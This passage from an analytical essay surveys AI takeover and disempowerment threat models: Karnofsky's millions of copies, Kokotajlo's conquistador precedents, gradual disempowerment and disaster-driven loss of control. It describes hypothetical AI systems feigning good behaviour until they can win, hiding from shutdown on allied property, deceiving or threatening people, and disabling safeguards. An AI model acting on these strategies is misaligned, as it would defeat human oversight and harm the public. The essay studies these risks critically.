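More recent data raise the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The earlier estimate of 7 million workers assumed 480,000 H100s for running models. If OpenAI stopped all training and research and used all its computing power to run copies, it could run about 25 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power, so all the world's AI chips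 could run perhaps 170 to 250 million. That is close to Karnofsky's figure, but he was counting the computers of a single developer. Given the uncertainty in Epoch's original estimate, the worldwide total could be anywhere from about 10 million to 11 billion.

One trend increases the number of copies of an AI that a developer can run, and another reduces it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so the same money buys many more copies each year. But developers now get some of their best results by letting a model compute for longer on each task. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that if the first human-level AI needs 100 times as much computing to run, its developer can run only 1% as many copies. Each copy might even cost more than a human employee.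 People would then have some time to study human-level AI before many copies were running.

### From numbers to power

Software can't hold territory, but Karnofsky expects people to supply most of what a large population of AI copies would need to defeat them. Because AI is profitable, he expects companies to use huge numbers of copies throughout the economy, perhaps including some that operate robots and weapons. Hostile copies would mostly behave well until they had a chance of winning, much as a population close to revolt avoids hopeless attacks on its government.

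People could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are, so the copies would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could keep running safely. They could pay for it with money they had earned, and human allies could own it for them. Some allies might help in return for money or a promise of good treatment later, and others because the copies had deceived or threatened them. With enough allies and weapons, the headquarters might deter an attack, as many small countries do. The copies could then build up machines and military equipment until they could beat everyone else.

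Karnofsky argues that keeping the number of copies small might not prevent this. If people ran only a few human-level AI systems, an escaped one would find plenty of computing power and few competitors for it.

Karnofsky calls these details speculative, and his most important claim, that a large population of AIs would probably find some way to protect itself, is a judgment. An obvious gap is the shortage of machines the AIs could use. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, although production was doubling every six months. Until there are many more robots, the comparison with the US armed forces applies only to headcount.

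Karnofsky also asks readers to imagine a planet of highly skilled people, with a population about the size of ours and growing fast, who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would certainly be worried, but the example better supports the claim that human-level AI could cripple infrastructure than the claim that it could take permanent control.

### The conquistadors

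In Daniel Kokotajlo's historical cases, by contrast, a few attackers faced enormous populations. He was responding to people who thought that an AI starting in one laboratory would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take control.

| Conqueror | His own soldiers | Target | Disease or civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | about 500 at first | the Aztec empire, with several million people | smallpox broke out during the campaign |
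| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | the Inca empire, which was larger | both, before he arrived |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 | major ports around the Indian Ocean | neither |

Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. The invaders had experience with this kind of conquest that the people they attacked lacked. Pizarro, for example, promised to meet the Inca emperor in peace and then seized him at the meeting, much as Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage.

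Matthew Barnett, replying to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which started a civil war. Barnett argued that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans had immunity to the same diseases. If he is right, the lesson for AI might be about pandemics and have little to do with clever strategy.

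Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that the Aztecs and Incas would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards after losing 90% of their people. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people is left with less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests work in "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books on the subject. He argued that Cortés had made his key alliance before smallpox struck, and that the losses at the time were nearer 50%.

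It is also doubtful that the technological edge was modest. Another reader quoted a military historian who considers the military technology of Native American armies thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia, and Portuguese warships almost unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo didn't think this conflicted with his account, since he had already called technology the main factor. But if the edge was that large, the cases don't show that a small one is enough. There is some evidence for a smaller edge. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* mentions that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

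Another difficulty is that Cortés relied on local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors, so one could say that the Aztecs' local enemies won the war with Spanish help. Kokotajlo accepts that allies were important and builds his theory on this. He describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory attracting allies for the next. An AI takeover might therefore start as a conflict between groups of people, in which AI advisers to one side gradually become the real rulers.

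The cases can't show how often such conquests succeed, because Kokotajlo chose three successes. He estimates that between six and a dozen other expeditions wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Afonso's is the best case against the objection about disease, but he took ports rather than whole empires. The cases still weaken the claim that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might need to exceed people only by as much as the most brilliant people exceed the average, which is somewhat above human level but far below superintelligence.

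### Numbers or better thinking

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a large population is the wrong thing to look for. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people need a civilisation to take over the world because of human limits. An AI could be far more capable than any person, and one running copy needn't correspond to one person. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, but put little weight on the number.

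They add that the disagreement may hardly matter in practice. Training a new person takes decades, while a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. Soon after AI becomes capable enough to take over with a million copies, a million copies will probably be running. This argument depends on copies being cheap to run. If Ord is right that the first human-level systems could be expensive to run, AI could reach that level well before anyone can afford to run a million copies.

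Extra workers also help more with some kinds of work than others. Suppose workers must do 5% of a project one step after another but can divide up the rest perfectly. Even unlimited workers could finish it at most 20 times as fast as one. Copies that also thought ten times as fast could finish it up to 200 times as fast, provided they didn't have to wait for physical experiments. Searching for flaws in software is easy to divide up, but writing a single strategic plan is not. Having copies write many mediocre plans wouldn't make up for the lack of a brilliant one unless somebody could tell which was best.

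Forecasts of AI populations often assume that the AIs also think faster and better than humans. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, imagines a "country" of 50 million geniuses, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He gives it "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". His example doesn't support Karnofsky's claim that numbers alone could be enough, because it also assumes exceptional ability.

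### Would the copies join forces?

Much of Karnofsky's conclusion depends on his assumption that the AI systems coordinate. Systems from different developers might have different goals. Even identical copies could conflict if each had the goal of keeping itself running, because each would be protecting a different system.

Large numbers also make a conspiracy harder to hide. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, people could expect about 300 warnings. But copies of one model would tend to behave alike, so perhaps none would reveal it. Karnofsky expects some AI systems to cause trouble early on, but doubts that scattered incidents would make the world stop using AI. Kokotajlo adds that the conquistadors won while fighting among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him.

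A related objection is that other AI systems would defend people. If 1% of 300 million copies turned hostile, 3 million would face 297 million. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries is no protection if their AI systems side with one another. Amodei argues that many systems might fail together because developers use similar training methods and most systems may derive from a handful of base models. He also warns that a small hostile minority could use technologies that favour attackers. These are good reasons not to rely on the defenders, but they don't show that most would change sides, so people could still have more AI systems on their side.

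### Switching them off

People could also turn off the servers. Karnofsky answers that the AI copies would hide, either by faking normal work on a company's computers or by moving to property that allies had bought. He suggests a huge population of them could fit in a fairly small space, perhaps underground.

Running a million digital workers in secret would be difficult with today's technology. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI works out at about 15 digital workers per H100, so a million would need roughly 70,000 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a figure of about 1,450 watts per chip, which means they would draw about 100 megawatts, as much as 80,000 American homes. An electricity company would notice, though it might mistake the site for an ordinary data centre. Copies scattered among paying customers' servers would be harder to find, and copies in any location would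 need less space as the cost of running them fell.

People might also hesitate to switch off AI, because by the time they saw the danger, doing so could mean giving up much of their economy and the systems they relied on for defence. Switching it off works best early, before people depend on it so heavily, but that is also when the evidence of danger is weakest.

### Generalists against specialists

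If teams of specialised AI systems beat any single generalist, as titotal expects, people with specialist systems for cybersecurity and defence might hold off a great many human-level generalists. But Amodei expects developers to be able to adapt groups of AI copies to particular tasks, and a human-level AI could also use specialist software, much as an ordinary chess player with a good program can beat the world champion. Whoever had access to the best specialist systems would have the advantage, and at the start that would probably be people.

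### Whether the population is already superhuman

Hundreds of millions of human-level copies could do things that no individual could, but so can a large company. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for a group that vastly outperforms any existing thinking system, including today's organisations, so size alone would not qualify. Kokotajlo describes a common objection, which he calls "The China Argument", that China is far more capable than any one person yet can't take over the world. He thinks the argument rests on a mistaken model of conquest, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on numbers alone, since China has over four times as many people as Karnofsky's first population of copies.

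Unlike a country's people, the copies could work without sleep and multiply in months. Epoch AI notes that millions of copies could also pool what they learned on the job, so that each gained skills from the experience of all the others. The population as a whole could be superhuman in most fields where work can be divided, even if every member remained at human level, so testing one copy would not show how dangerous the population was. As with titotal's team of specialists, whether such a population counts against the strong claim depends on what counts as one AI.

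Human-level AI might not stay at that level for long. Epoch estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 staff combined, not all of them researchers. If several million copies could do the same research, they might soon produce something much more capable than themselves. Karnofsky's scenario therefore differs most from the usual fear of superintelligence if progress stalls near human level, or if the copies act before building their successors.

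## The view that people could lose control without any AI seizing it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control even if AI systems never turn against people, as they do in most accounts of AI takeover. Companies, governments and individuals would hand work and decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better than people. Eventually the institutions that run society would no longer need people and would gradually stop serving them.

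### How dependence protects people

Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues add a less obvious reason, that these systems can't function without people. A company needs workers. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so a ruler who lets the population starve also weakens himself. Culture depends on people too, because only cultures that kept their members alive and productive could last. That constraint disappears once AI can do the work. Tom Davidson criticises much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) but thinks its point about culture is a great one.

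Competition then pushes even reluctant employers to let people go, because a company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read and watch, and ideas that are bad for people can spread without harming the systems that produce them.

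A loss in one of these areas speeds up losses in the others. For example, voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, and win policies that make them even richer.

If people's influence over society shrank by 2% a year (an invented figure), no single year would look like a coup, but people would have lost about half their influence after 34 years and 87% after a century. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice such small losses until they had ceded authority, and that gradual loss of control still lacks a formal definition that would let anyone measure it.

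Sienicki and Sienicki point out that depending on AI is not the same as being permanently disempowered by it, since people might still be able to regain their influence. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a reason to doubt this in a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast. He said that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from taking the work back.

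Governments funded by oil are a rough test of the claim that states serve their people because they depend on them, since these governments need little from their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Dependence is evidently not the only reason states serve their people, though Norway's government has never been able to do without Norwegian workers altogether.

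### How capable the AI would have to be

This argument requires AI that is at least good enough and cheap enough to replace most human labour. No single system has to be superhuman or plot against anyone. AI might not have to match the people it replaces, since an employer may accept somewhat worse work at a hundredth of the cost. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the process as starting with "AIs with general capabilities", which displace workers until people can't afford to live.

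That is well short of superintelligence, but it is still demanding. Together, the AI systems would have to do the work of lawyers, farmers, nurses and soldiers, and much of that work needs robots. People might keep real bargaining power until AI could do nearly all essential work. If they still did an essential tenth of the work, they could halt the economy by refusing to do it, much as a few thousand power workers could today.

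The process could start much earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Those teams could drive out people who work without AI if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a similar process in private life. As AI gives better advice, people who make their own decisions get worse results than those who follow it, so they stop deciding for themselves and lose the skill. The paper compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to manage another person's affairs.

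If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the strong claim is false, because people could permanently lose control to AI that surpassed the best people in only a few fields. The weak claim could still be true, since helping someone to spread a disease takes a much narrower set of abilities than replacing most workers. But a gradual process gives AI time to improve. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to lose control as AI passes human level and becomes superintelligent. In that case, broadly superhuman AI would exist before the loss was complete, even if the loss didn't require it.

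### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Christiano had described a related process in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. Some goals are easier to measure than others. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how much crime it has prevented. Christiano expects AI to make people better at achieving measurable goals than the other kind, because AI can try huge numbers of strategies for reaching a measurable goal and keep whatever works. A police force that relies on AI to reduce reported crime may end up suppressing complaints, and a company that relies on AI to raise profits may end up manipulating its customers.

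At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI, and that AI pursues measurable goals of its own. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The process can begin with quite ordinary AI, but it can finish only if AI can out-reason and manipulate people well enough to defeat large attempts at reform.

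He also describes a more violent ending, "going out with a bang". Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well at first because that gains them influence, and society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war or a serious cyberattack starts a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. Because these systems seek power, this version belongs with the arguments about takeover. They need to understand the world well and hide their aims, but they don't need a shared plan.

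*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In the paper's example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and fake media have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe anything they hear can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

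This scenario requires AI that can do several kinds of serious damage, including to power grids, but no single system has to be able to do all of them. Its weak point is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains why a collapse would spread, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and the world did recover from the pandemic.

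| Account | How people lose control | What AI has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | Most human work, more cheaply |
| Christiano, "whimper" | Institutions pursue measurable goals that people can't correct | Out-reason and manipulate people in pursuit of those goals |
| Christiano, "bang" | Influence-seeking systems stop cooperating during a crisis | Understand the world, hide its aims and run much of society |
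| Kasirzadeh | Many harms weaken society until it collapses | Several kinds of serious damage, spread across many systems |

### When people supply the aims

People can use an AI that has no aims of its own to pursue theirs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his work on power-seeking AI, describes the dangerous kind of system as one that is very good at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power over people would achieve. A government or a small group could provide the planning and the understanding itself, so the AI would only need to be very good at the tasks. With Stuxnet, the computer program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, people chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the attack.

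Dictators have always depended on soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who can quietly ignore orders. Obedient AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and censors would remove that check, and a ruler could then deliberately disempower nearly everyone. The AI would have to be good at surveillance and fighting but could be poor at most other things.

A few people using AI to seize power could supervise only so many systems, and they would have to communicate with each other, which would give police and rivals a chance to catch them. They would also die eventually, so their rule would be permanent only if their successors or machines could maintain it. Some people would still be in charge, so humanity would have lost control only in the sense that almost everyone had.

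### Ownership, votes and good advice

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment would probably also leave a few people in power, unless the AI was misaligned. His main objection is that people would lose their wages but still own the companies and computers, and therefore receive the income. AI could invest their money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, copies are cheap to make, so competition would push those wages down to about the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. Most people own little capital, so a minority would become extremely rich, though humans would still own the wealth.

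Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. According to another reply, a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lives on investments or benefits, everyone is in the pensioner's position. Kulveit also distinguished formal power from real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them.

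Another reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up more power after seeing what happened to Louis XVI in France. On this account, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere. The reader accepted that persuasion played some part, since aristocrats read Voltaire and other writers who wanted them to have less power. The reader added that AI that produced most of the world's culture might persuade people in a similar way.

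Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control. They could ask honest, superintelligent advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

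The replies to this are plausible but less specific. Leaders already often ignore good advice. Heads of government may also serve the state more than they control it, and AI that served the state could leave them approving decisions they had no real part in. Some leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and those who refused could fall behind those who accepted.

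Davidson is skeptical of this view, but when he tried to build the best case for it, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down distant dangers, because customers prefer it. The AI doesn't seek power, but it diverts more than 99% of the resources it manages to things of no value to people. Davidson still doubts that this could last, since millions of AI researchers working for years would probably learn to align AI better. One reply was that safer AI might perform worse, so competition could stop companies from using it even after it was invented.

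### Switching off and fighting back

GideonF (2025) argues in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that competition and influence-seeking within institutions could disempower people even if no AI resists. People could presumably still switch the systems off, but, as in Karnofsky's scenario, they might depend on AI so much that doing so would cause too much harm, especially if no trained people were left to take over.

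People might act long before that. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He argues that the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers rebelled against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance, partly because AI threatens highly skilled workers who may be better at organising. He imagines serious conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people it has pushed aside.

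His criticism is fair, but the examples also support Kulveit. The looms and threshing machines stayed, and Jedlička accepts that the revolts had little lasting direct effect. The striking screenwriters had more leverage because studios still needed their scripts. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance to AI would have to succeed before AI could do most of the work. Davidson's argument that a gradual danger leaves time to respond has the same weakness, because the response would also have to come before then. In his argument's favour, the warning is already public, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) took it to a general audience in October. But *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether a society that has already become worse at telling what is true could recognise the problem and organise a response.

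Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while China's government tightly controls how companies use AI. So disempowerment might advance far in one place and stall in another. Christiano expects countries that hold back on AI to fall behind economically and militarily. But they would only have to remain able to feed themselves and deter an attack, and a country with nuclear weapons might manage that for a long time.

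## The view that a recoverable disaster can lead to a permanent loss

People may fail to recover from a disaster even when recovery is possible. An engineered pandemic or a long blackout could leave them with harsher governments, weaker alliances and less trust in one another. Years later, humanity might permanently lose control in a crisis that it would otherwise have survived. On this view, AI far too weak to take over the world can still contribute to a permanent loss by causing the first disaster.

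### The argument as a sum

Let *d* be the chance of a recoverable disaster. Let *p*₀ be the chance that humanity permanently loses control if no such disaster happens, and *p*₁ the chance if one does. The possibility of a disaster then adds *d* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) to the total risk of permanently losing control.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that AI causes a disaster in the next 20 years, and that the chance of a permanent loss is 10% without the disaster and 15% with it. The added risk is 20% of the 5-point difference, or 1 percentage point, which brings the total to 11%. Multiplying 20% by the full 15% would overstate the added risk as 3 points, because it would include losses that would have happened without the disaster. If direct takeover by AI accounted for 4 of the original 10 points, the added risk from a disaster would be a quarter of the risk from direct takeover.

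This table shows how much the result depends on the two inputs, both of which are guesses. The last four columns give the change in total risk in percentage points.

| Chance of a disaster | If it lowers the later risk by 5 points | If it raises it by 1 point | If it raises it by 5 points | If it raises it by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20% | −1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
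| 50% | −2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

Nick Beckstead, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this kind of argument about disasters in general in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He compared events that kill hundreds of millions of people with events that kill everyone. He considered the smaller kind much more likely for pandemics, nuclear war and most other dangers, and guessed that civilisation would probably recover from one. But if the smaller kind is 20 times as likely, and one in 20 of those disasters leads to a permanent loss, the two kinds are equally dangerous to humanity's long-term future.

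Beckstead made a possible exception for AI, because he thought it might be about as likely to cause extinction as a lesser disaster. If the two were equally likely, and one lesser disaster in 20 led to a permanent loss, the indirect route would be only a twentieth as dangerous as the direct one. The argument therefore matters most if recoverable AI disasters are much more common than successful takeovers. That would be the case if takeover requires much more capable AI, so people who accept the weak claim have the most reason to worry about the indirect route.

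### How one crisis makes the next one worse

A disaster can do lasting harm by damaging whatever people would use to deal with the next one. A criminal gang can take over a city this way. It frightens witnesses and bribes police officers, and each success makes the next one easier. By the time residents understand how powerful the gang has become, there may be no honest police force left to call. They lose the ability to stop the gang well before it controls everything.

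Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. In a polycrisis, several harms interact and do much more damage together than they would have done separately. He assumes that no company or country dominates the world, that events move slowly enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. Even so, he thinks AI could weaken society's ability to respond to trouble in four ways:

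- unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, including attempted coups
- dealing with constant attacks and accidents could use up money and staff, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks
- rich people could buy protection from the harm and lose interest in fixing it
- disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problem is

A hypothetical example shows how a small overload can grow. Suppose a government can handle ten serious incidents a year, and each one it fails to handle reduces its capacity by one. With ten incidents a year, it copes indefinitely. With eleven, it misses one in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth, after which it has no capacity left. However, if it learns enough from its failures to add one unit of capacity each year, its capacity stays at ten and it misses only one incident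 a year.

Bales doesn't try to settle whether real societies behave more like the first government or the second, which is mostly an empirical question. He deliberately looks at cases where the harms from AI outweigh the benefits, so he mostly leaves aside the possibility that AI would also strengthen cyber defence or make governments more competent. He shows that such a catastrophe is plausible but doesn't estimate its probability.

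### From disaster to permanent loss

Frightened voters often accept government powers that they would refuse in calmer times. In February 1933, the day after a fire at the German parliament, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the Nazi government kept it in force until 1945. Governments often give such powers back, though sometimes late. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, seven years after the war ended.

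Obedient AI soldiers and police could make it harder for citizens to get their freedoms back. Beckstead suggests in his post for GiveWell that an authoritarian government might establish itself while the world was weak and then use advanced technology to make its power permanent. More recently, *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways that an AI-enabled coup could produce a totalitarian regime. One is "secret loyalties", in which someone trains an AI that appears to serve everyone but secretly works for that person.

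A recoverable disaster could also lead to a permanent loss through conflict between countries. If a country blames a rival for an AI-assisted attack, the two may fight, or build weapons faster and share less information about accidents. During the Cold War, for example, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme. Beckstead worries that a violent, authoritarian world would also build advanced AI less carefully, which would make a misaligned superintelligence more likely. The original disaster might then matter mainly because it changed who built the most powerful AI and how much time they spent on safety.

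In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a world under this kind of pressure. At least three companies are within six months of one another in AI capability. AI goes from transforming the economy to superintelligence in six months to three years, and no company or government is ready. Several dangers become serious at about the same time: war, an engineered pandemic, a company or country using AI to seize power, and AI escaping human control. Nobody behaves absurdly given the pressure. Companies fear their competitors, armed forces put capability before safety, and each blames the others for forcing it to hurry.

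Hobbhahn considers this his median scenario for catastrophe, not for the future as a whole. He finds it unsatisfying because he can't predict which danger would come first. An earlier disaster would increase the tension, but the scenario doesn't require one. Superintelligence is arriving throughout, so the scenario doesn't show that modest AI is enough for a permanent loss.

A disaster could also leave institutions too weak to deal with the next AI accident. Sotala calls the result *global turbulence*, in which disruption makes it harder for countries to coordinate and plan ahead, so another out-of-control AI project does more damage than it would in a stable world. In his "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, people contain several attacks, but the last one might succeed only because the earlier ones exhausted the defenders.

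Finally, people might hurriedly put AI in charge of their defences. Suppose a cyberattack spreads through a country's banks and hospitals in minutes. The defence ministry may decide that waiting for human approval is too slow, and let its AI disconnect networks and strike back on its own. People might have made the same change over ten years of ordinary competition, with time to test the system and notice its faults, but after an attack they might have only a few weeks to do so.

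Bales argues that a polycrisis reduces how capable a misaligned AI has to be to take over, because people may already have given AI systems a great deal of power and would find it harder to organise against them. It also reduces how strongly an AI has to want power, since an attempt would be less risky. Concentrated power is also easier to seize. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish found South America easier to conquer than North America because a few rulers held most of the power in South America, so a single strike could capture it. If he is right, a disaster could lower the level of capability needed to permanently disempower humanity, even if AI did not improve.

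### Disasters as warnings

A disaster might instead make a permanent loss less likely by frightening people into taking precautions. In the illustrative calculation, if a disaster cut the later risk from 10% to 7%, a 20% chance of a disaster would reduce the total risk by 0.6 percentage points. titotal expects failed AI attacks to make later ones harder in this way.

Beckstead accepts that warnings happen but thinks people learn rather narrow lessons from them. People often mention the 1918 flu when they argue for better preparation against pandemics, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. In the comments on his post for GiveWell, Sören Mindermann objected that the flu was not a failure of international cooperation, and that a disaster countries could have prevented by cooperating might teach them to cooperate on other dangers. Beckstead replied that failures of cooperation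 had led to many terrible wars without making countries much better at dealing with climate change.

Governments did respond to the world wars, founding the League of Nations after the first and the United Nations after the second. But the League failed to prevent the second war, so even a general lesson may not last. The kind of disaster probably matters too. If terrorists used AI to make a pathogen, governments might respond with faster vaccines and checks on who can order DNA, but these wouldn't help much against an AI that was trying to take control. An AI that had escaped its developers and attacked people on its own would be a much more relevant warning.

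People can also get used to warnings. In Hobbhahn's scenario *Catastrophe through Chaos*, AI agents regularly try to deceive their users or turn off the safeguards that restrict them, and some of their mistakes kill people. Developers compare these deaths to accidents with self-driving cars, and everyone keeps using the systems because the benefits still clearly outweigh the harm. The developers are right about their current systems, but their success with them encourages them to build more dangerous ones.

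To be a useful warning, an event would have to frighten people without weakening them. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 killed very few people, yet within a year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. A disaster that killed ten million people would be harder to ignore, but it would do more damage to the institutions that had to respond. Bales accepts that a polycrisis could make people warier of AI but doubts that this would leave them better off overall. He offers no figures, and I know of no good evidence on whether the average large disaster would raise or lower the later risk.

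### What happened after past disasters

The Black Death is the closest historical test, because it killed a larger share of humanity than any later disaster. According to figures that Beckstead cites, it killed 75 to 200 million people between 1346 and 1350, or 17 to 45% of everyone alive, including 30 to 60% of Europeans. Other estimates put the worldwide share nearer a tenth. These shares of today's world population would be between 800 million and 3.6 billion people.

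Europe recovered slowly. England's population took more than two centuries to return to its earlier level, but the survivors were often better off because workers were scarce, so wages rose and peasants could leave their lords for better terms. Colin Rust, a reader of the GiveWell post, pointed out that historians usually credit the plague with social progress in western Europe. Beckstead answered that the plague struck before the rapid scientific and social progress of recent centuries began, so it can't show whether that progress would survive a similar shock.

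After the plague, serfdom largely disappeared in England, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later imposed it more harshly. The plague was more severe in some regions than in others, but it was not the only cause of this divergence, because towns and trade also differed. Still, a region's population could recover under institutions very different from those it had before.

Bombed cities offer a more precise test, because economists can compare badly damaged places with others nearby. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War and destroyed about 2.2 million buildings. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), found that even large temporary shocks like these had little long-term effect on the size of cities. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* summarises their result as a return to the pre-war trend within about two decades.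 In a later paper covering 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a city typically regained its share of the country's manufacturing and even the specific industries it had lost.

*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* finds that Hiroshima's old pattern of homes and businesses had returned within five years of the atomic bombing. The bomb had destroyed the centre but spared the outskirts, so people could have rebuilt the city around its surviving districts instead.

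Over the same period, Japan went from an empire at war to a democracy whose constitution renounced war. Someone who looked only at population and industry would conclude that the bombing had changed little, and would miss how much the wider war had changed the way Japan was governed. Most people would call that change an improvement, but an occupying army could have imposed something worse.

Recovery can depend heavily on who governs afterwards, as it did in Germany after the Second World War. Broadstreet reports that bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japanese ones did, while those in East Germany followed a different path. East Germany spent four decades under communist rule. Its government fell in 1989, so the setback was long but not permanent.

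These cities also had advantages that the victims of a worldwide disaster would lack. Their countries still had undamaged farms and towns, and the United States sent aid. If every country suffered at once, nobody outside could help. The cities' recovery is good evidence that people return to useful places and rebuild, but it is weak evidence about what would happen after a global collapse.

Violence can change attitudes for centuries. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns that had massacred their Jewish residents during the Black Death with towns that hadn't. Nearly 600 years later, the towns that had carried out massacres had more attacks on Jews and more votes for the Nazi party. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that people whose ancestors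 had suffered most from slave raids trusted their neighbours, relatives and local government less. But the slave trade lasted for centuries, so a single disaster might have a weaker effect.

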